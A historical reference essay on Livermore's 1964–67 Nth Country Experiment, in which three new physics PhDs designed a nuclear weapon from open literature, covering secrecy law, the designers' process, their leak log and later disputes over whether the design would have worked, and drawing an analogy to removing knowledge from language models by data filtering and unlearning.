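# Designing nuclear weapons from open literature: the Nth Country Experiment, later outsider designs, and what they suggest about models that rebuild removed knowledge

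## Background: nuclear secrecy, and removing knowledge from language models

The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, one of the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons, ran the Nth Country Experiment from 1964 to 1967. It asked young physicists with new doctorates and no weapons background to design a nuclear weapon using only the open literature, meaning unclassified publications, from textbooks to government reports. In the 1970s, a few students and a journalist attempted similar designs without a laboratory's support. People who worried about the spread of nuclear weapons followed these efforts closely, because they were evidence of how much protection secrecy could give when the underlying physics was available in every university library.

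Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, face a similar problem. Some try to remove a dangerous subject from a model while keeping the physics, chemistry and biology that make the model useful. Secrecy raised the question of what a capable person can work out from the surrounding science when a subject is withheld. The same question now applies to models.

### The Nth country problem

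The experiment took its name from a policy debate. The United States tested its first nuclear weapon in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949 and Britain in 1952. For the rest of the 1950s, American officials discussed the "fourth country" problem, or which state would be next. France and China were the obvious candidates when the State Department (1957) wrote a study for the first formal intelligence estimate on the subject. In that estimate, from June 1957, analysts judged that up to ten countries had the potential to make nuclear weapons on a limited scale, and they were almost certain that more states would have them within a decade. The National Security Archive (2005), a research institute that collects declassified records, has published the estimate.

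In February 1960 France became the fourth country to test a nuclear weapon. Nobody could say how many more would follow, so analysts replaced "fourth country" with "Nth country". Two studies from that year already had the phrase in their titles. Fred Iklé, Bernard Brodie and four colleagues wrote one at the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the US Air Force. The National Planning Association, a private policy group, published the other, *The Nth country problem and arms control*, with a technical report by Davidon, Kalkstein and Hohenemser (1960). In *The Role of Smaller Powers*, published in the journal *Daedalus*, the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty (1960) reported that a group of scientists working under the American Academy of Arts and Sciences had judged in 1958 that twelve nations, including France, could start a successful weapons programme in the near future and that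 eight more could follow shortly.

President John F. Kennedy made the best-known statement of this worry on 21 March 1963, when a reporter asked whether he still had any hope of a treaty banning nuclear tests. According to the transcript, *The President's News Conference* (1963), he was "haunted by the feeling" that without success there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He called such a world "the greatest possible danger and hazard".

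Three months later, the intelligence agencies were calmer. In a June 1963 estimate, also published by the National Security Archive, they predicted that nuclear weapons would not spread widely over the next ten years. They put the price of a minimal capability, enough for two weapons a year, at $140 million to $180 million, which they considered fairly cheap. The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Kennedy was describing what might happen if diplomacy failed, while the analysts were guessing what governments would choose to do, and the analysts agreed that the number of countries *able* to build a weapon was growing. How fast it was growing depended partly on how hard a weapon was to design, which an experiment could help determine.

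### Material, design and manufacture

A nuclear weapons programme needs fissile material (plutonium or enriched uranium), a design, and the equipment, specialists and considerable practical skill to build the weapon. The exercises in this reference test only the ability to produce a design. No participant in any of them held fissile material or built a weapon.

The American *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 4–3–61* (1961) divides the minimum requirements for a weapon a little differently, into a supply of natural uranium, the means of getting weapons-grade material out of it, and the scientific and technical ability to design and fabricate the weapon. Two of the three concern material. The analysts thought a country would need from a few years to a decade to go from deciding on a weapon to having a crude one, and that the plants for making material would probably take up most of that time.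 They estimated that Canada, with its large nuclear industry, might explode a device one to two years after a decision, Sweden after three to four years, and Italy, India and Japan after five to six.

Design worried them much less. They noted that information on weapons technology was spreading and accepted that a country with the material could in theory design and make a weapon without testing it. They doubted that any government would do so in practice, and thought it highly unlikely that a state would stockpile an untested weapon of original design, because its reliability would be uncertain. A design can therefore impress an expert reader and still not be one that a military would want to rely on, which matters when judging what the Livermore physicists achieved.

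This suggests that secrecy about design was never the main obstacle. The National Security Archive (2025), introducing its latest release of documents on the experiment, still calls access to fissile material the most significant barrier to proliferation, and in the same sentence defends the special protection of design information. These positions are compatible. A state that must build its own reactors and separation plants has years to work on a design, so secrecy about design may hinder it little. A group that stole or bought material would not have that time, and the difficulty of designing and manufacturing a weapon would be its main remaining obstacle.

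### What the government published in 1945

Physicists were the first to restrict nuclear information. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, Leo Szilard and other scientists in the United States began urging their colleagues in 1939 to hold back papers on uranium fission, and by June 1940 a committee of the National Research Council was reviewing such papers before journals printed them. But a Soviet expert noticed how few articles on the atomic nucleus American journals carried in 1940 and 1941, and concluded that the Americans had made the subject secret.

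On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published the *Smyth Report*, a history of the atomic bomb project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Some of its supporters thought that citizens needed to know what atomic weapons were to judge policy on them. Those in charge of secrecy also wanted it published, reasoning that too many people knew too much for complete silence to hold, and that an official account would set the limit of what anyone was allowed to say. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, made this second purpose plain in his foreword. The report released the "basic scientific knowledge" behind the work but withheld the full story.

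Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, traces the censorship of the report's chapter on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Smyth had first written about the laboratory at some length, but by April 1945 Groves and his advisers had told him to cut the approaches to the weapon problem itself, the metallurgy and a considerable part of the chemistry. They did not object to the nuclear physics. Groves's reason for cutting the metallurgy was that an average scientist could hardly do such work anyway without the materials. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, concludes that the report leaves out more than it reveals. Nineteen years later, the Livermore experiment started from nearly the same split, with basic physics public and weapons engineering secret.

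Groves told Congress in 1945 that the big secret was "that the thing went off", and that the world's scientists learned more from this than they could have from anything else (quoted in Burr, 2003, *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*). Smyth agreed. In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), he argued that scientists everywhere had known the basic principles before the American project got under way in 1940, and that Hiroshima supplied the one missing fact, that a practical bomb was possible. After that, he thought, any great industrial country with competent scientists and engineers could make one, given time and an enormous engineering effort. He was defending his own book, and he admitted that nobody could estimate how far published information or espionage had speeded up other countries. Still, any later test of designing a bomb from open literature has to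 allow for the fact that a physicist in 1964 already knew the problem had a solution, which physicists in 1942 did not.

### Restricted Data and Atoms for Peace

Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of an atomic energy law, in December 1945, would have left basic scientific information free and controlled only the related technical information. Quist explains that legislators found they could not separate the two, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 controlled nearly all of both under a new legal category called Restricted Data. Since 1954, the law has defined Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material, and the use of that material to produce energy, except data that the government has declassified.

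Restricted Data differs from other American secrets in two ways. First, anything that meets the definition is secret from the moment it exists, or "born classified", while other information becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it. Second, information can be Restricted Data even if the government neither owns it nor paid for it. A private person who works out something that meets the definition, alone and from public books, has created Restricted Data. The law does not forbid working it out, but it does forbid passing the result to anyone without authorization, and in principle the person could lose the right to keep it.

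In practice the government has usually asked for cuts before going to court. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear programme, requested cuts to an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe in *Scientific American*. The magazine complied and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. Rules from 1998 require the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary to decide personally, in writing, that privately generated information is Restricted Data. The Livermore physicists worked under older, simpler rules. The laboratory gave them "Q" clearances, which permit access to weapons information, because without them they could not lawfully have handled their own results.

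While this rule stayed in force, the amount of public information about nuclear energy grew. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed sharing the civilian uses of nuclear energy with other countries, in a speech to the United Nations that became known as Atoms for Peace. The 1946 law had let the commission release information only if doing so would not adversely affect national security. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed release wherever there was no "undue risk", a test that leaves room for judgment, and required the commission to review its secrets continuously. Large declassifications began in 1955. The United States, which had treated help with reactors as help with bombs, now supported reactors abroad and relied on safeguards to stop governments from diverting material to weapons. Quist judges that some of the releases went too far and gave other countries more help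 towards weapons than anyone had expected. Congress took a similar view after India's nuclear explosion of 1974, and in 1981 it gave the Department of Energy power to control certain information that was no longer secret.

By 1964, a reader without a clearance had the pre-war physics, the Smyth Report, a decade of publications on reactors, and a large postwar literature on explosives and shock waves. The Livermore physicists counted this material among their advantages over the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, in a passage that the National Security Archive reproduces. They granted that Los Alamos had more people, more experience and stronger motivation. Weapon design remained Restricted Data throughout.

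### How a language model learns, and how developers remove a subject

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which developers set by training. They collect a great deal of text, split it into tokens (words or parts of words), and have the program estimate, at every position, how probable each possible next token is. The training procedure then shifts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Training lowers the average of −log *p*(next token | preceding tokens), which grows as the predictions get worse.

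A language model learns facts during training, without anyone entering them, because they help it predict text. A model that has learned some chemistry, for example, is better at guessing how a sentence in a chemistry textbook ends. It learns methods of reasoning and connections between fields for the same reason. This knowledge is spread across the model's parameters and mixed with everything else, so developers can't remove a fact by deleting one part of the model. After this stage, developers usually train the model further on examples of good answers and teach it to refuse some requests. A model that refuses a request may still have the knowledge to answer it, so teaching refusal is different from removing knowledge.

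Data filtering happens before training. Developers screen the text collection with keyword lists or a smaller model that scores each document, and leave out whatever deals with the selected subject. They have to decide how much to remove. A narrow filter misses fragments in places such as news stories and footnotes, while a wide one removes science that people want the model to know. Senator McMahon's colleagues faced the same problem in drawing their dividing line. Changing the filter later means repeating the training, which is expensive.

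Unlearning acts on a model that already exists. Developers change its parameters so that it no longer shows the selected knowledge. A common recipe uses a "forget set" of text on the unwanted subject and a "retain set" of text on everything the model should keep. One of the simplest versions reverses ordinary training on the forget set while continuing it on the retain set, which amounts to minimizing

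*L*(retain) − λ · *L*(forget),

where *L* is the prediction error on each set and λ is a number that fixes how hard the procedure pushes towards forgetting. Other methods disturb the model's internal signals whenever the unwanted subject comes up. The name promises more than the definition does. Unlearning, as defined here, concerns what a model shows, and a model that has stopped showing something may or may not have lost it.

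Retained knowledge is what a person or model still knows after the removal. Reconstruction means starting from that knowledge and recovering the withheld subject, either by reasoning from the retained science or by assembling fragments that remain public. The Livermore physicists resemble a filtered model more than an unlearned one, because the laboratory picked people who had never worked on weapons, rather than people who had known the subject and then had it removed.

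That difference complicates any test on models. If a model answers a question correctly after unlearning the subject, it may have derived the answer, which would be reconstruction, or it may have kept the answer all along because the unlearning didn't suppress it for that wording of the question. A filtered model may likewise remember the answer from a few relevant documents that the filter missed. To show reconstruction, an experimenter has to rule out memory first, and that is much harder with a model trained on trillions of words than with a young physicist, who can be asked what he has read.

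## The Nth Country Experiment at Livermore, 1964–1967

Livermore asked its physicists what they had read, whom they had talked to and which buildings they had walked through. Most of the resulting record is still secret. Livermore produced four reports on the experiment, and the Department of Energy has released two of them with heavy cuts. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) contains the rules, short biographies of the physicists, a chronology and the designers' own conclusions. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) contains a talk that two of the designers gave to officials afterwards, with some of their answers to questions. W. J. Frank, a veteran Livermore weapons designer who had been at the Manhattan Project's Oak Ridge laboratory during the war, coordinated Livermore's replies to the designers during the experiment.

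### The rules

Frank told officials in 1968 that after the Second World War many people had believed the atomic bomb depended on a secret that would fit on a few pieces of paper. He granted that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but he thought most technical people considered understanding much harder to pass on and at least as important to a design programme. Nobody had looked very thoroughly into the minimum a country needed to design a weapon. Livermore therefore set aside treaties and the production of fissile material, which Frank called the first major technical problem, and studied only the invention of a design. Historians still know little about how the laboratory's managers approved the project.

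In April 1964 the laboratory drew up its ground rules, which A. J. Hudgins, the physicists' only contact, set out in a memorandum. It called for a credible nuclear explosive with a "militarily significant yield" (yield is the energy a weapon releases), designed "with a modest effort" by a few well-trained people. Nobody defined "credible" or "militarily significant yield". Hudgins gave only a working context, in which a small nation that built a few of the weapons would significantly affect its foreign relations. When an official later asked the designers whether they had ever received a definition, they could only quote this passage. They also had to decide for themselves when the work was finished.

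The designers could use any unclassified source they could find if they identified it. They could ask for secretarial help, literature searches, calculations and experiments. Each request went in writing through Hudgins to an informal committee of Livermore staff, and had to state the problem and the conditions for solving it. The staff who did the work could use only information and techniques from the open literature. When they ran a calculation for the designers, they sent back the results but kept the computer program.

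The rule about writing existed because a weapons designer who hears a bad idea may give himself away, and Frank wanted to avoid "such well known security leaks as raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". The committee also decided that its staff would never volunteer anything beyond the exact question. Frank admitted that they sometimes behaved like a New Englander who tells a tourist that the road goes to Boston without mentioning that he is driving the wrong way. He knew that this might slow the designers down and that a real Nth country would not work like this, but the laboratory accepted these drawbacks because a hint would have ruined the experiment.

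The last rule let the designers ignore manufacturing and assume that someone could make any material into any shape. An appendix to Frank's report by C. R. Henry, also of Livermore, gives some idea of what this assumption left out. Henry estimated that a small complex for producing the weapons would need about 400 operating and technical staff. He did not estimate how long the complex would take to build, and he expected the fissile material to be by far the largest expense.

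### Three physicists with new doctorates

Livermore first chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had both just arrived on temporary research appointments and agreed to give the project half their time. Dobson had a first degree in chemistry and a doctorate in experimental atomic physics from the University of California, Berkeley. Pipkorn trained as an electrical engineer at Princeton before taking a doctorate in solid-state physics at the University of Illinois. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965. He wrote his thesis on liquid helium at the University of Wisconsin and was doing his military service as an Army officer assigned to Livermore as a research associate. All three had received their doctorates in 1964.

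Before their device was tested, Dobson and Selden wrote down what they had known at the start. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, though he had taught himself the parts his thesis required. He understood in general what a chain reaction was, partly from an exhibit made of mousetraps and ping-pong balls, and he knew there were two ways to start one in a weapon. His wife had worked at Livermore as a chemistry technician until 1961, so he also knew the chemists stayed late during test series to analyse debris. He had never thought seriously about how to build a bomb.

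Selden had taken one semester of experimental nuclear physics from a professor who had been at Los Alamos during the war and spent part of one lecture reminiscing about it. The Army had given him a three-hour presentation on the effects of nuclear weapons, without technical details. He said he knew nothing about explosives except the name of one of them. Glenn Werth, a Livermore scientist, interviewed him in Washington for the post. Selden was worried by how little nuclear physics he knew and tried to bring up every scrap he could remember, but Werth did not seem to mind how little he knew. Selden found the interview very strange, and understood why only when he reached Livermore and learned about the experiment.

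They were ignorant of weapons but abler than most physicists. Frank described them to officials as typical of the physicists Livermore hired, who arrived without training in the specialised fields that weapons work draws on. But when officials asked him whether any three physicists could have done the work, his answer was in effect no, according to the National Security Archive. Livermore selected its physicists strictly and its postdoctoral researchers more strictly still, looking for a proven ability to do independent research, and he placed these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

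Popular accounts have often made them sound less qualified. The *Guardian* headlined its 2003 article "How Two Students Built an A-Bomb", but there were three of them, they were postdocs, and they designed a bomb without building one. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) has the right number but still calls them students in the title, although the article describes them as postdocs. The *Guardian* also called the experiment a US Army project, and Nautilus wrote that Pentagon officials launched it. Burr corrected the *Guardian*'s claim in 2003, pointing out that Livermore belonged to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission and that civilian scientists managed it. The mistake may come from Selden's rank.

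The experimenters held Q clearances only so they could handle their own results. They worked inside the laboratory's fence and recorded their daily progress in classified notebooks. They wrote that they never saw any classified information except documents the experiment itself generated.

### The harder approach, and three stages of understanding

Dobson and Pipkorn began in May 1964. The open literature described two general approaches to a weapon, and they decided early that they had time to develop only one. They also had to choose between two fissile materials, because the fictional "Nth Country Treasury Department" had told them the country could afford to produce only one. By December 1964 they had chosen the approach that looked more difficult. Selden, who arrived three months later, could not remember ever having heard of it.

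Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, writes that the designers chose the more difficult task just because they thought it would be more interesting. They gave other reasons themselves. They thought the harder approach had more potential for later development and would use the material more efficiently, and their choice of material also limited the available methods. But they admitted that the problem seemed "more sophisticated, challenging, and hence appealing", and added that they could have submitted a design of the easier kind much sooner. F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, the two Livermore physicists who reviewed the design, saw this as a natural preference for scientists, but suspected that a real government would care more about quick results than an appealing problem. They also doubted that a government would let its weapon scientists make choices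 for the sake of the national economy, as the designers had done in choosing a material. The experiment's length is therefore a poor guide to how long a hurried team would need for the simplest design that might work.

The first year and a half went slowly. Dobson and Pipkorn had their own research to do, and they later wrote that they worked hardest when the committee wanted to see the notebooks. They tended to work separately and duplicated some of each other's work. In 1965 they began asking the laboratory for tests of individual parts, and by December they had a first complete design.

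When they wrote their report, the participants divided their progress into three stages that they had not noticed at the time. They began with the basic concepts of how a weapon works. During 1965 they turned these concepts into numbers and worked out the main parts. In 1966 they learned to calculate well enough to show how the whole device would behave, which let them see the weaknesses in their earlier work. In the autumn of 1965, they felt only that they had to complete certain calculations before they could submit anything. They wrote that none of them had decided to start on a new course or suggested submitting what they had. They felt that the design had to work, because the task was to produce a credible one, and they thought they would need "a month or two" to finish.

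The last stage took them most of a year. They produced the first version of the final design in April 1966, replaced it with a second the same month and submitted that in September. The full report followed in December, and they were still making corrections in March 1967. Some of their attempts to save time had the opposite effect. For example, they decided against one request to the laboratory, then spent considerably longer convincing themselves that their own estimates were adequate. "It was incredible how we kept underestimating the time," Selden told officials afterwards. They wrote that if they had known how long the last stage would take, they would have submitted a design from the stage before.

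This admission is important because the designers did not recognise the limits of their 1965 understanding at the time, and they improved on it partly because they had planned poorly. A team with a strict deadline might have submitted the weaker design and been just as confident in it.

The released pages give these stages without the reasoning behind them. In Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Just Declassified Cold War-Era Docs About DIY Nukes*, Wellerstein says he finds this the most regrettable loss. He is more interested in how the designers arrived at a weapon than in the design itself, and would like to know whether they followed the same path as the scientists at Los Alamos and whether working from open sources favours one path.

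### How much work it took

The designers estimated the total effort at three person-years and described how they divided it. The last column below shows each person's share of working time multiplied by the length of the period.

| Designer | May 1964 to December 1965 | 1966 | Approximate person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dobson | quarter time | half time | 0.9 |
| Pipkorn | half time | none | 0.75 |
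| Selden | full time for the last half-year | full time | 1.5 |

Selden did about half of the work, even though he joined last and knew the least about the subject. Pipkorn did roughly a quarter, so accounts that mention only two designers leave out a substantial part of the effort. Selden and Pipkorn overlapped for most of 1965, although the National Security Archive's 2025 introduction says in one passage that Selden joined when Pipkorn left. Not all three worked part-time, contrary to a State Department notice from the period. According to Selden's biography, he worked full time from March 1965, which would add a few months to his share in the table.

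The two released reports give different figures for how much of this effort went into writing. In the 1967 report, the designers estimated that their comprehensive report had taken them about four months, or half a person-year. In the 1968 briefing, Frank said that they had spent almost half of the three person-years on the final report and other documentation. That leaves about two and a half person-years for design by the designers' estimate, but only a little over one and a half by Frank's. The difference may be that Frank's "other documentation" included the notebooks, written requests and records of possible leaks that the physicists had to keep. The designers also warned against simply subtracting the writing time, because putting their ideas in order had improved their understanding of the subject.

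Neither figure includes the laboratory's work. The committee stood in for the support groups that a real country would have used to run experiments and some computations. The experiment therefore measured the work of a small design team with competent help that responded slowly to written requests.

### The log of possible leaks

Because the experiment took place inside a weapons laboratory, the designers could have come across secrets, and Hudgins's rules made it their responsibility to avoid them. Dobson and Selden therefore recorded every incident they could remember that might have given them a hint, in an appendix that reads like a conversation between them. Dobson listed the buildings he had entered, including the sheet metal shop where he had gone to have a lid welded. Selden did the same and reported what Pipkorn had told him.

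All three had gone to the laboratory's open houses for employees and their families, where they saw test areas and large machines but learned nothing they considered useful. Dobson thought this "speaks pretty well for the people who classify things". In December 1965 they also attended a family lecture on the weapons programme by Carl Haussmann, who announced early on that he would try not to say anything useful to any Nth country that might be listening. Selden wrote in his notebook that the talk had not helped the project, though seeing one warhead had made them very curious about its design.

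Hints from colleagues were harder to avoid. One told Dobson that he would now learn how nuclear explosives worked and began to talk about thermonuclear weapons, the much more powerful kind that the experiment did not cover. Dobson cut him off and left. Another colleague had an interesting paperweight on his desk, and the designers speculated about what it was but never asked. In autumn 1965 a department secretary rushed to collect the notices for a seminar because someone had sent them out before they were declassified, and the designers concluded that the topic must matter to the laboratory. One evening a colleague asked them to lock up a classified document overnight. They did so and never found out what it was about.

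The closest call came in July 1966, when Selden heard someone in the next office describing a new problem at the blackboard. He caught the word "detonation" and left. Later that day he explained the experiment to the man and asked for a warning in future. The colleague agreed, and said that Selden would probably have been disqualified if he had stayed to listen.

Dobson pointed out that none of the remarks in these episodes would have counted as a leak if they had come from someone who knew nothing about weapons. They were informative because the designers knew that the people around them did know about weapons. Similarly, the designers probably noticed the paperweight only because it was in a weapons laboratory. A real Nth country's physicists would not work in such surroundings, although Selden thought that a real country would do much better than the designers had at finding out what went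 on at Livermore.

An encounter outside the laboratory may have mattered more than any of these. The reviewers removed where Selden had been and whom he had met. By his account, he learned nothing that the team did not already know, but he came away more confident and thinking that he might manage to be "a successful impostor as a bomb designer". Dobson said that Selden's new confidence in their understanding had greatly encouraged him too. Selden also met the physicist Richard Feynman, a veteran of Los Alamos, at a summer science programme that July. They discussed liquid helium, and Feynman later told a small group stories about safecracking and wartime security.

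The designers logged even a paperweight as a possible leak, which makes deliberate cheating hard to believe. The log is weaker evidence that nothing useful got through, because the designers were judging their own exposure and people cannot always tell where an idea came from. They recorded one further possible leak, which they had found in the published literature, but the reviewers cut the whole entry.

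### What helped and what got in the way

The designers knew that readers would compare them with wartime Los Alamos, and declined to make any technical comparison. They did claim some advantages, and decades later Dobson still put one first. "The big advantage we had," he said in an interview that Nautilus quotes, was that "we knew it could work". General Groves had said much the same to Congress in 1945. But knowing that some design would work gave them no way to tell whether theirs would.

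The experiment's rules largely prevented the designers from getting criticism of their work. Frank thought they lacked "the vital feedback process" of explaining and defending their ideas in front of equally talented people with different backgrounds. The designers thought that submitting a final design on paper was in one sense harder than preparing one for a test they would take part in, because with a test they could have learned from the construction and made changes. Experienced designers learn much of what they know from each other in these ways, and it is never written down.

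The designers spent a great deal of time wording their written requests and interpreting the answers, and misunderstandings remained. Early on, they were embarrassed by how little they knew and "reluctant to appear more foolish than necessary" to the senior Livermore staff who answered them, so they postponed some requests and never sent others. Later they went to the other extreme and explained at length what they already understood, so that the staff could give them a suitable answer.

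After the experiment they told officials that a major part of the problem had been coming up with the right questions. The laboratory would calculate almost anything they could specify but was not allowed to volunteer information, so their progress depended on understanding the weapon well enough to know what to ask for.

By the end, the participants were fairly confident that their final design was credible without a test. They saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon without testing, but they remembered once being as uncertain about fission weapons and thought further study might change their minds.

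### The hypothetical test and the briefings

Nobody built the device. In April 1967 Livermore's weapon specialists worked out on paper and by computer how it would have performed, using programs that the designers had never had. They then told the designers to assume that a test had taken place and gave them the results. The designers had specified the measurements they wanted from the explosion and had changed their yield prediction at the last minute, which Frank called traditional. On 10 April the committee gave them a small party with a cake that read "Welcome to the Club". The party celebrated "N = 6", since five countries had by then tested nuclear weapons.

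The chronology in Frank's report describes both the final test and a 1965 test of one of the parts as hypothetical. Wellerstein is right that the physicists did not build an atomic bomb "in any sense of the term". Some later accounts suggest there were real explosions. Gizmodo writes that Livermore hired the physicists to see whether they could design and test a nuclear weapon, and Nautilus mentions "a few controlled explosions".

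The laboratory then sent Dobson and Selden to brief the government on the experiment. Pipkorn, who had left the project in 1966 after becoming a regular member of staff, did not take part. After rehearsals at Livermore and the RAND Corporation, they briefed the Atomic Energy Commission, the Central Intelligence Agency, the State Department, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and several military bodies. In the summer of 1968 they gave the final version at the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Sandia and Livermore. They spoke as representatives of their country's atomic energy commission, in the style of the *Huntley–Brinkley Report*, a television news programme with two presenters. Selden showed a cartoon of himself at work with a do-it-yourself kit and a black cat. He said that the laboratory's staff had been more helpful than the cartoon suggested, but that the experiment "was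 truly a do-it-yourself project".

Officials asked the two men nearly a hundred questions, from how difficult the work had been to what information they would now tell their spies to steal. The officials had to phrase these questions carefully, because Livermore wanted to keep the men in what Frank called their "unclassified" state, and a leading question could have revealed classified information. The government let anyone know that the experiment had used unclassified sources and had succeeded, but almost any further detail was secret, and someone suggested classifying the briefing as "Unclassified–Restricted Data".

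Dobson and colleagues wrote at the time that the laboratory had given them the test results in April 1967, and part of their briefing covered what they had learned from them. This doesn't quite fit a popular story that Dobson told journalists decades later, in which the designers didn't learn how they had done until the tour was over. After their last presentation at Livermore, he recalled, Frank took them aside and told them that the device would have worked. Nautilus describes "radio silence" until then. Perhaps the early results were only the measurements that a real test would have produced, and Frank was the first to say plainly what he thought of the design. Outsiders can't settle the question because the reviewers removed the results.

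The isolation ended in September 1968. The laboratory's directors and the committee held two open meetings with Dobson and Selden, where staff could ask the leading questions that everyone had avoided. Germain and Frank told them how American weapons had developed, and the two men visited Livermore's explosives test site and the Nevada Test Site. Dobson left to teach physics and spent his career at Beloit College in Wisconsin. Selden joined Livermore's fission weapon design group and, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Technology Hits the Cost Barrier*, stayed at the laboratory until 1979, then moved to a senior post at Los Alamos. He later became chief scientist of the US Air Force.

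In March 1969, after almost half a year among professional designers, Selden added an epilogue to the last report, looking back at the experiment with what he had learned since. Of all the documents, it would best show how an outsider's understanding compared with an insider's. The Department of Energy has released the epilogue's opening paragraph.

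## How good the Livermore design was, and what one experiment can show

Selden's epilogue might have settled whether the Livermore design would have worked. Without it, the main evidence that the design would have worked is three remarks, made at the time or later from memory, by people who had seen Livermore's calculations or at least attended a briefing on them.

The most quoted remark about the design is Frank's. By Dobson's account, which the National Security Archive reproduces, Frank told him and Selden in 1968 that the device "would have made a pretty impressive bang" if anybody had built it, and that the bang would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". Frank was well placed to know, because he had edited the volume that contains the laboratory's evaluation. But Dobson repeated the conversation to journalists some 35 years later, and "the same order of magnitude"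 is a loose phrase. The Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons (the energy of 15,000 tons of TNT), so a physicist using the phrase may mean anything from roughly 5 to 50 kilotons, and the range is wider in casual talk. Burr, summarising the press reports in 2003, wrote that the device would have had as much explosive force as the Hiroshima bomb, which is a stronger claim than the one Dobson remembered Frank making.

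Robert Fulton, an official in the State Department's Office of Politico-Military Affairs, called the design "workable" in a notice inviting colleagues to a briefing on the experiment. He had already heard the briefing at the Atomic Energy Commission, so he was probably repeating what Frank, Dobson and Selden had said there. He was not a weapons designer, and he mentions no other assessment. The notice is good evidence of what Livermore told Washington, but it adds little to Livermore's own opinion.

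According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), Dobson and Selden also noticed that civilian officials in their audiences seemed stunned while the scientists did not seem surprised, and they concluded from this that they had succeeded. Weapons scientists who thought the design hopeless might have reacted differently. But Livermore had told its listeners not to give anything away, so their reactions are hard to interpret.

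Frank's introduction to the briefings is better evidence than any of this. In the version from the summer of 1968, which Dobson and colleagues print, he told his listeners that the experiment's success was itself an unclassified fact. He said this at the time, to audiences cleared for weapons information, which that summer included Los Alamos staff who could have objected. He had also already read the laboratory's criticisms of the design. Officials seem to have accepted this, since one asked whether Livermore had been surprised at the "successful outcome" and another asked what it would have done if the experiment had not succeeded. Reviewers have cut Frank's answers to both questions.

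What Frank meant by success is less clear. Livermore had never defined its goal precisely. The natural reading is that Livermore's specialists thought the design met the goal, but he could have meant only that the experiment had finished and answered its question.

### The critique by Eby and Germain

Eby and Germain critiqued the design in the volume that Frank edited in 1967. Their main finding is that the laboratory's detailed calculations, made with computer programs the designers never had, disagreed with two of the designers' numbers. Reviewers have removed the two numbers and the explanation of what those numbers measured. The released text does not give the size of the disagreement.

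Eby and Germain also thought the designers had been too sure of their predicted yield. The result was extremely sensitive to something about which the designers admitted having very little firm information, so a small error there could produce a large error in the yield even if the rest of the calculation was correct. Eby and Germain concluded that "confidence in the expected yield is unwarranted". They gave another reason, which reviewers have cut, for "conservatism" in predicting the yield. The word suggests that they thought the designers had predicted too large an explosion, though it doesn't prove it.

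Some of Eby and Germain's complaints were about the designers' explanation. They could not work out from the sections on the final design and its test how the designers had reached their predictions. The designers had not estimated how much one effect would change the yield, and had given no real reason for what they believed about it. Part of the critique dealt with an earlier version of the final design. The designers also changed their yield prediction in February 1967, a month before the volume's date, so the two sides may not always have been discussing the same numbers.

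The surviving criticisms of the design's performance all concern how large the explosion would be and how well the designers could predict this. Eby and Germain do not write in any released line that the device would have failed to explode. They may have done so elsewhere, because the critique's summary breaks off after the words "the Nth Country designers arrived". The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History goes further than the released lines support, saying that Eby and Germain had little confidence in the experiment's success and argued that the open literature could not tell the designers whether their device would sustain a chain reaction. But the designers had raised the gap in their information themselves, and Eby and Germain agreed with them and drew a conclusion about the yield.

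### Wellerstein's objection

In his 2012 essay, Wellerstein argued that the public record did not show that the experiment had succeeded. The designers believed their device would work, but he found nothing in the 1967 report to suggest that anyone else did, and the released lines of the critique all suggested doubt. He thought Frank's remark about Hiroshima was almost meaningless without knowing what units Frank had in mind. He allowed that the design might not have been a failure, but considered it unwarranted, "if not actually misleading", to cite the experiment as proof that nuclear weapons are easy to design.

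He guessed that the device would have produced a few kilotons at most, if it had worked at all. He doubted that three new PhDs had enough of the necessary skills between them, and thought that three more experienced physicists with some knowledge of engineering and chemistry might have done better. He called this a hunch.

He also had a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on who the designers were. As he understands it, the hardest part of designing a nuclear weapon since the Manhattan Project has been gaining confidence that it will behave as expected. American and Soviet designers gained that confidence by correcting their equations against a long series of test explosions. He wrote that nobody could get it by calculating a particular weapon from first principles, certainly not in 1964. The Livermore physicists had no tests to learn from, so they could have produced a good design without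 good reason to trust it.

Wellerstein was right about the evidence he had, but the lack of an endorsement in the 1967 report proves less than it seems to. Frank wrote in the preface that he would summarise the experiment's conclusions in two statements, and reviewers removed both. Those statements may well have included the laboratory's verdict.

Documents that the National Security Archive published in January 2025 weaken Wellerstein's claim that there was no evidence of success. The experiment's coordinator called it successful in 1968 in front of weapons designers, and a State Department official used the word "workable". This is evidence, but it comes from the sponsor without any reasoning. The documents contain no yield, calculation or reply to Eby and Germain, so outsiders still cannot check the claim of success, as Wellerstein complained.

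Wellerstein described the experiment somewhat differently when he commented to Gizmodo on the 2025 release. He said its entire point was that heavy-handed secrecy would not stop even a country with only three PhD physicists from designing a weapon. He did not mention his earlier doubts about the design, so these comments should not be read as a retraction.

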